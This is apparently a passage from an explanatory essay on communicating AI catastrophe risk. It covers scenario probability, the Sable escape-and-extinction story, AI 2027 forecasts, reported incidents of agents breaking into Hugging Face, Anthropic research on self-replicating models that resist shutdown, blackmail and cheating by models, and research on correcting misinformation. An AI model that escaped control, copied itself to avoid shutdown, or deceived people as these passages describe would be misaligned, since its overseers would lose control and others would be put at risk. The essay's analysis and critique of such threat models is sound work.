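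These critics mostly wanted evidence about the companies' conduct. Coxon could have given it without explaining how AI would kill anyone, but he may not have had much. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it might cut corners under pressure (*Scoop*, 2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* defends him as more specific than the summaries suggested, because he called the companies' safety work inadequate to that pressure rather than fake. Outsiders could investigate that claim, for example by checking whether companies spend less time on safety tests when a competitor is about to release a model.

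Forlini sees one advantage in the lack of detail. Other researchers may find it easier to speak up if the first one to do so didn't have to prove anything.

### The arithmetic of one story and many

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story coming true is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, even though each step is likely given the ones before it.

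If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. A critic who finds each story far-fetched and a writer who thinks the overall danger is high could therefore agree on all of these probabilities.

The 40% figure depends on the routes being independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. This is doubtful because most of the routes require the same conditions, such as an AI system that seeks power and developers who don't notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that these conditions hold, that each route has a 50% chance of success if they do, and that every route fails if they don't. Each route still has a 5% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%.

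| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One story with five steps at 70% each | 17% |
| The same story with a second, independent way to complete each step | 62% |
| Ten independent routes at 5% each | 40% |
| Ten routes at 5% each that share a condition with a 10% chance | 10% |
| Ten routes at 5% each that all succeed or fail together | 5% |

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a danger look too small. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the estimate of his chance at the sixth should be higher than it was at the start. Similarly, an AI system that had already fooled its developers would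 be more likely to fool a cloud computing company. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

People who read a story don't usually multiply the probabilities of its steps. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times higher, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. A writer who explains why an AI system turns on people may likewise make the story more believable while lowering its probability.

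### One story as an illustration

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from a fictional company, Galvanic, and wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky knew the tone might put people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening", he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

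On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the story's setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set it close to the present because a later date would have required more invented technology, giving them more chances to be wrong. They expect the real future to be so strange that an accurate account would seem absurd, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they also slowed the plot down because readers would have found a faster one harder to believe.

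In *Resources for Part II*, on the same website, they write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a few choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. They claim that many paths lead to the same end. They think ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they had no room for them, so they gave Sable several options at many points instead. This corresponds to the 62% case in the table, provided the options are independent and a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

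AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for a 40-minute video about the book. The video cuts or simplifies several plot points to save time, and changes others to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. These changes are sensible for a video, but they don't make the events more likely.

Critics attacked the details anyway. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mocks the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its laboratory-made cancer that kills humanity and for making AI researchers the first victims. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that it will rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair,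 because an optimistic forecast also depends on a series of steps.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) examined the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found that these also relied on stories. In the chapter on why AI systems would have alien motives, they counted a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about another imaginary AI, but almost no research on real models. They think the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes blackmail and cheating, shows motives that are all too human. They also object that the theory makes no predictions about today's models that could prove it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect current models to behave in ways that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, but that expectation is loose enough to fit a great many results.

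According to Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI system. These questions apply to all the stories. More stories about how an AI system might win would do little to answer the first or third question, which is another form of the problem of shared conditions.

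### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the coming years almost month by month and has two endings, one in which most of humanity dies. In the introduction, its authors compare it to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They thought writing out the whole story would reveal connections they had missed, and concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. They worked on the story and the supporting forecasts in parallel for months, so the plot is not simply the output of a model.

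The title of *AI 2027* made the forecast look firmer than it was. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were somewhat later. They have since moved those dates several times. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the story, a similar system exists by early 2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and reminds readers that the group had said it would update in both directions. In its next update, the group shortened its estimates slightly.

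In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened its authors' forecasts. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before that, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

Publishing each change is a strength, because readers can compare the old estimates with the new ones and with what happened. They couldn't check a vague warning this way. But the dates only let them check the early part of the story, about how fast AI improves. If such a researcher arrives in 2027, that won't be evidence for the later chapters about biological weapons and drones.

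### Arguing from capability

Some people argue from how capable AI will be instead of telling a story. Coxon warned that companies will soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that can "acquire real power and resources" (Fortune, 2026). Yudkowsky has long made the same kind of argument by pointing out that a beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win.

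The chess argument's great advantage over the Sable scenario is that it still holds if any one method fails. However, chess players start with equal pieces and can act only on the board. An AI system would start with whatever access people had given it, and the claim that it could "hack anything" doesn't account for machines it can't reach. The analogy is strong evidence about a contest between a system and people of very different ability, but someone still has to show that the contest would take place on terms like those of chess.

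*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) also begins with capability but defines it more carefully. It defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times in the essay. Unlike films, the definition includes the limit that the physical world may respond too slowly for the copies to use their full speed. An outsider can check a model against most of these criteria, which is hard to do with "superhuman".

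### Starting from present incidents

In the same January essay, Amodei advised people to discuss AI risks soberly. He wrote that during 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He blamed them for a backlash that tied the subject to political identity, so that by 2026 AI's opportunities drove many decisions even though the danger was closer. He thought much stronger government action might become necessary, but that it would need better evidence and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules".

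Amodei's September essay seems to follow this advice at first, starting with a recent, well-documented incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But he also wrote that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and had sacrificed themselves for the group, which sounds like religion. His sentence about the botnet then left out most of the steps. Greg Notch, one of the security specialists Sabin interviewed, compared the idea to a science-fiction plot, the kind of reaction Amodei had warned others about eight months earlier.

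Anthropic added the missing detail on October 12, in a research post about how AI models might copy themselves across cheap devices. It found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) includes reactions collected by Reuters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis.

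Amodei drew objections when he left out the steps, and Anthropic still drew them after including some. The second discussion was more useful because Martin was arguing about a particular experiment, and Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, could explain which result troubled him: a worm might improvise new ways to hijack devices. Anthropic also gave a date that people can check soon, suggesting that small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, found the possibility reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely it is.

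People who start from incidents also have to describe them fairly. Ortutay reports that some researchers object to the phrase "rogue AI" because it makes agents sound human when they were taking steps to fulfil people's instructions. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tries to replace the phrase with an exact description. Newport says the agents behind the summer's attacks all had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few or no checks on their commands, and long periods without supervision. He proposes that companies stop building that kind of agent, and thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing so.

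Newport's version is clearly better than "AI could kill us all", because a regulator could write a rule about each of the four properties. But it poorly represents what the Anthropic researchers meant. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent at all, so he has replaced that forecast with a problem he thinks already exists. Restricting these agents would probably also be a greater loss than he thinks, because customers increasingly want agents that work alone for hours.

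### The dispute over the Terminator

When people who warn about AI don't provide a picture, editors often choose one for them. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". Javorsky objects that the image suggests a scheming machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when real AI systems have no malevolence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has similarly complained that if people think the worry is about armed robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity, they will naturally find it ridiculous.

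Effective Altruism Forum user skluug thinks these communicators have misremembered *The Terminator*. In the film, Skynet turns on people because it decides they are all a threat, not because it hates them. In the sequel, it fights back when they try to shut it down. This is close to the standard argument that an AI system with almost any goal might remove whatever could stop it. Skluug thinks the film and the real concern share two ideas, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals.

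skluug also questions the honesty of denying that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*, arguing that people do so mainly to avoid sounding crazy, when they should be asking whether the resemblance is real. The denial may also fail, because a listener who hears that the danger is nothing like the film, and then hears about machines that exterminate humanity, will suspect a misunderstanding or a trick. As evidence that films can help, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that work on asteroid defence won political support. But a real comet had also struck Jupiter a few years before, and Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

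Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and the usual objection is wrong. But the film's account of how the machine wins is poor, and the line in which Skynet "becomes self aware" just before it turns on people encourages the old mistake of thinking that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. Skluug concedes that the film mostly leaves out superintelligence because the humans need a fighting chance, and someone who accepted the whole comparison would prepare for a war against robots.

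The Future of Life Institute has tried to supply other stories. It has run a competition to imagine worlds with friendly AI, and sponsored a contest for television scripts in which AI is used fairly. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally until a rare murder shakes their confidence. The institute has also released a frightening short film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. People send the drones, which have no feelings or plans, so the film avoids the malevolent machines Javorsky objects to, but it is just as alarming as the films she dislikes.

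### Who gains from a warning?

Many critics think vivid warnings serve the companies that issue them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi", told the Associated Press that the arguments appeal to AI companies because they help recruit "certain types of folks". David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" for "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit itself.

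Trent (2026) sets out the charge most fully in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. In Trent's account, Anthropic builds the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for audits and limits that only a few large companies can afford. Trent accepts that swarms of agents that write attack programs and hide are a real security problem, but objects to Anthropic's remedy.

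One of Trent's examples works against the argument. Trent points to laws with thresholds around a $100 million training run, a sum that Anthropic would hardly notice but that would ruin a startup. A startup that can't afford such a run would fall below the threshold and be exempt from the rules. The objection is stronger against Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, because competitors who agree to slow down together can also protect their lead.

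In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale took place on November 19, and the Associated Press called it the biggest of its kind ever. Karpf's more practical doubt is about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's backers pay them well, they won't be independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government requires them and can impose fines.

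Coxon had expected people to dismiss his warning as marketing. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He also left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but warning that both companies are reckless is unlikely to raise their price. Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation for his posts, though it may explain some of Anthropic's.

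The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amodei acknowledges that its warnings get it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", but answers only by describing the company's intentions. Fear has also hurt the company. Trent relays a jibe by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the fear-mongering finally worked in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models.

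The people who dismiss the warnings also have interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate as much work as possible with AI, and they open their essay by acknowledging that critics say their work "will destroy the world". These interests don't determine whether their count of fictional words in Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter is accurate, and anyone with a copy of the book can check it.

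## How can a wrong story be corrected without dismissing the risk?

A writer can correct a scenario with accurate facts and still leave readers with a false idea of the danger. In a September 18, 2026 essay, Sharp answered that month's warnings by listing real safeguards. Several people have to take part in a nuclear launch, a person reportedly has to activate Russia's Dead Hand, and most large companies and banks keep offline backups. Sharp concluded that "everyone needs to relax a bit" and that people should treat leading AI developers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

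The safeguards are real, but each one protects against a particular route to disaster. Authentication establishes who is giving a launch order, not whether the order is wise. If a president ordered a launch because faulty software showed incoming missiles, the president would pass every identity check and the crews would receive a genuine order. An offline backup lets a bank restore its records as they were when the copy was made. If an intruder had been quietly altering accounts for two months, the recent copies would contain the altered figures, and the bank would have to work out which copy to trust.

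Sharp also objects that the warnings assume people will be "completely powerless to intervene", which is a reasonable challenge to any scenario. But Sharp can "maybe imagine" agents that escape, run on rented computers and scam people for money to pay the bills, and that is a large part of many loss-of-control scenarios. Sharp doubts only that such agents would have malicious designs of their own, or that people would have no way to respond. Agents can cause harm without malice, so the argument depends on people being able to respond, and the essay doesn't describe how they would.

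### GPT-2 and the cost of false alarms

Sharp also argues that the people giving these warnings have been wrong before. The examples are OpenAI's caution over its GPT-2 model in 2019, Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level jobs, and his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Only the GPT-2 case is old enough to judge, because Amodei gave the job losses one to five years and set no date for the catastrophe. Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders unfalsifiable, but a claim that nobody can test can't have been proven wrong.

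GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a text for several paragraphs, often coherently. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". These applications included misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI didn't suggest that GPT-2 could escape or kill anyone. It called the decision an experiment, said "We are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. Headlines soon described a model that might be "too dangerous to release".

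OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy in August, which gave people who wanted to misuse such a model a few months to do so. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of this one model, but it was right about the kind of harm. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models. None of the operations seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

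A precaution can be sensible even if the harm usually doesn't happen. Suppose a delay costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. The delay is worth it whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%. A company that delayed every time the chance was 15% would be making good decisions, even though about 85 of every 100 delays would prevent no loss.

Critics could then call those 85 cases false alarms, and the company might lose people's trust. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Jungkyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people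 in the southeastern United States for a 2019 study and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer that gave some groups more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of frost, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

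People who warn about AI can't copy this method fully. Forecasters can check whether it freezes on about 30% of the nights when they gave a 30% chance of freezing, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A tornado warning also expires within about an hour, while most AI warnings never expire, so people can argue for years about whether one was false. A warning that names the model, the harm and the period would at least shorten that argument. OpenAI's announcement did most of this, but the headline version left out the harm, so readers could imagine a much bigger one.

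### What corrections achieve

People often keep using a claim after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which participants read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint cans and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one explained that the closet had been empty. About 30% of participants still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as what caused the toxic fumes. Of these participants, 97% remembered the correction.

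One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, the fire no longer has a cause, and people may prefer a complete account with a false part to an incomplete one. In a later version of the experiment, participants who also learned that the cause was arson relied on the paint and gas about as little as people who had never read about them. Most other studies have found that a replacement explanation reduces the influence of the false claim without removing it. In Kan and colleagues' three experiments, a replacement explanation consistently helped, and under some conditions it removed the influence completely, provided the correction also stated which claim was wrong.

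The US Air Force denied the story about a drone killing its operator, but did not replace it with an account of what does go wrong with armed drones.

Reviews of many studies also find that corrections work only partly. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false claims still had a small effect after correction.

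Corrections of scientific claims may work better than a 2023 review by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín suggested. The review found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined how far a correction reduced the false belief with how much of the belief remained, which counted as a negative number. Joe Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, would make it look as if the diet had done nothing.

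Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they were asking whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and never said corrections had no effect. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who has read a correction believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who haven't. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers seem less likely to publish studies in which corrections failed. Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages, since the studies differ so much.

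Some communicators avoid corrections because they fear a backfire effect, in which the correction strengthens the false belief. The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published five experiments in 2010, two of which found this effect among people already inclined to believe the claim. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice".

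*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 920 people rated 21 false claims and about half of the people received corrections. Three weeks later, none of the claims had backfired more among people who saw corrections than among those who didn't. Apparent backfires were most common for claims that people rated inconsistently even without a correction, so many of the backfires in earlier studies may have been measurement noise.

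A correction may also reach people who have never heard the false story. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such corrections backfire, in three experiments with 1,156 people. The corrections generally did not make people who were new to the claim believe it, though the results were mixed when people had reason to doubt the correction. This could matter for AI, because many readers will distrust a reassurance from a company that sells the technology.

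Corrections that make people suspicious of information in general are probably a bigger risk than corrections that strengthen belief in the false story. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on false health information, cites a study by Hoes and colleagues which found that fact-checks and media literacy tips could make people more sceptical of true information as well as false.

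Corrections also miss many of the people who need them, and their effect fades. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. After Barack Obama released his birth certificate in 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. *You don’t have to tell a story!* tested whether corrections work better as stories. The corrections lost some of their effect after a delay, and the story format didn't give the expected advantage.

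*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends a correction with four parts: the fact, the myth, the reason the myth is misleading, and the fact again. The order may not matter much, according to four experiments reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Lewandowsky and colleagues put more weight on a detailed explanation of what is true than on the order. They also advise leaving a myth alone if few people have heard it and it is unlikely to do harm.

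### Finding out what readers need to know

A writer who wants to supply a replacement explanation has to know what readers already believe. Many experts guess, and their guesses are often poor because they no longer remember what it was like to be a beginner. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) start from the principle that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't know yet. Their method, which began at Carnegie Mellon University about 30 years ago, has five main steps:

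1. Researchers ask members of the audience what decisions they face and ask experts what bears on those decisions. They then draw a diagram of the factors, with arrows to show which affect which.
2. They interview members of the audience, beginning with open questions so that they don't teach people the answers. A larger survey can then show how common each belief is.
3. They compare the two pictures and look for gaps and mistakes that could change a decision.
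4. They write a text that fills those gaps, in words the audience uses.
5. They ask readers to think aloud as they go through the draft, revise it, and ideally compare its readers with a control group in a randomised trial.

The interviews can reveal mistakes that experts wouldn't think to correct. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s in which Americans talking about climate change mentioned the ozone hole and spray cans but rarely energy use. Someone with that understanding might care a great deal about the climate and give up spray cans rather than use less energy. A voter who wants better encryption because of the launch-codes story is making much the same mistake.

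Experts can also lack relevant knowledge. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe an example from Kenya in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant to reduce foodborne illness, but the farmers refused. The experts hadn't known that customers feared the chemicals and did not want to buy treated meat.

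The interviews don't have to be expensive. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 are often enough to find the most common beliefs. If one person in five holds a belief and would mention it, 15 interviews with randomly chosen people have a 96% chance of finding it. For a belief that one person in 20 holds, the chance is 54%. The interviews can't show how common either belief is, so the survey is used to measure that.

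*The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) describes how researchers have adapted the method to new technologies, but work on AI seems to have used only parts of it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares AI experts with the public using rating scales, which measure how risky people find AI but not how they think the harm would happen. In *RiskLens* (2026), participants drew diagrams of how they would assess an AI product's risks, before and after exploring past incidents. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students in Budapest come close to the method's second step, but they were about imagined futures, and the researchers had no expert diagram to compare the answers with.

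### A correction of the launch-codes story

"An AI could steal the launch codes" is a good candidate for correction because the story is well known and points to the wrong remedy. The error is in the access route, and the expert model puts the danger earlier, in the warnings and advice that reach a president. Interviews would have to establish what readers believe, but many probably imagine a launch as something like logging in to a bank account. A short correction for them might read:

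A nuclear launch needs people as well as codes. In the United States the president gives the order, officers pass it on, and crews carry it out. The launch codes only help to show that an order is genuine and to unlock the weapons, so stealing them would not be enough for an AI to fire the missiles itself, despite what people often say. Specialists worry more that AI software could give a false warning or bad advice to a president with only minutes to decide, who might then issue a genuine order with the correct codes.

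A writer can correct the story by stating the false claim once and explaining what is wrong with it. The story was attractive because it offered an answer to how AI could lead to a nuclear war, so the writer also answers that question. Sharp's version stops after the point about authentication, so readers who accept it are left with no other explanation of how AI could lead to a nuclear war and may conclude that it couldn't.

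The short text leaves out forged launch messages, which are still a real concern and should be in a version for officials. It gives no probability because nobody has a reliable one. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that readers may care more about whether the source of a correction is trustworthy than whether it is expert, so a retired missile officer might be a better author than an AI company.

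Some test readers might conclude that nuclear weapons are safe from AI because the codes are, and others might think that a chatbot already advises the president. A good question for them would be what the government should spend money on to prevent an accidental nuclear war, asked again a few weeks later. Asking only whether an AI can steal the codes would not be enough, since people in the warehouse experiments remembered the correction and still used the false claim. If most readers still chose stronger encryption, the text would need another draft.

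Someone who believes the original story will ask how to protect the codes. The corrected version raises the harder question of what AI software may contribute to the warnings and advice that reach a president, and what independent evidence officials must have before acting on its output. A government could ban AI from early warning, but it might then lose software that helps recognise false alarms. It could instead allow the software and require satellite and radar data to reach officials through separate systems. That would preserve an independent check only if officials had time to compare the two reports.
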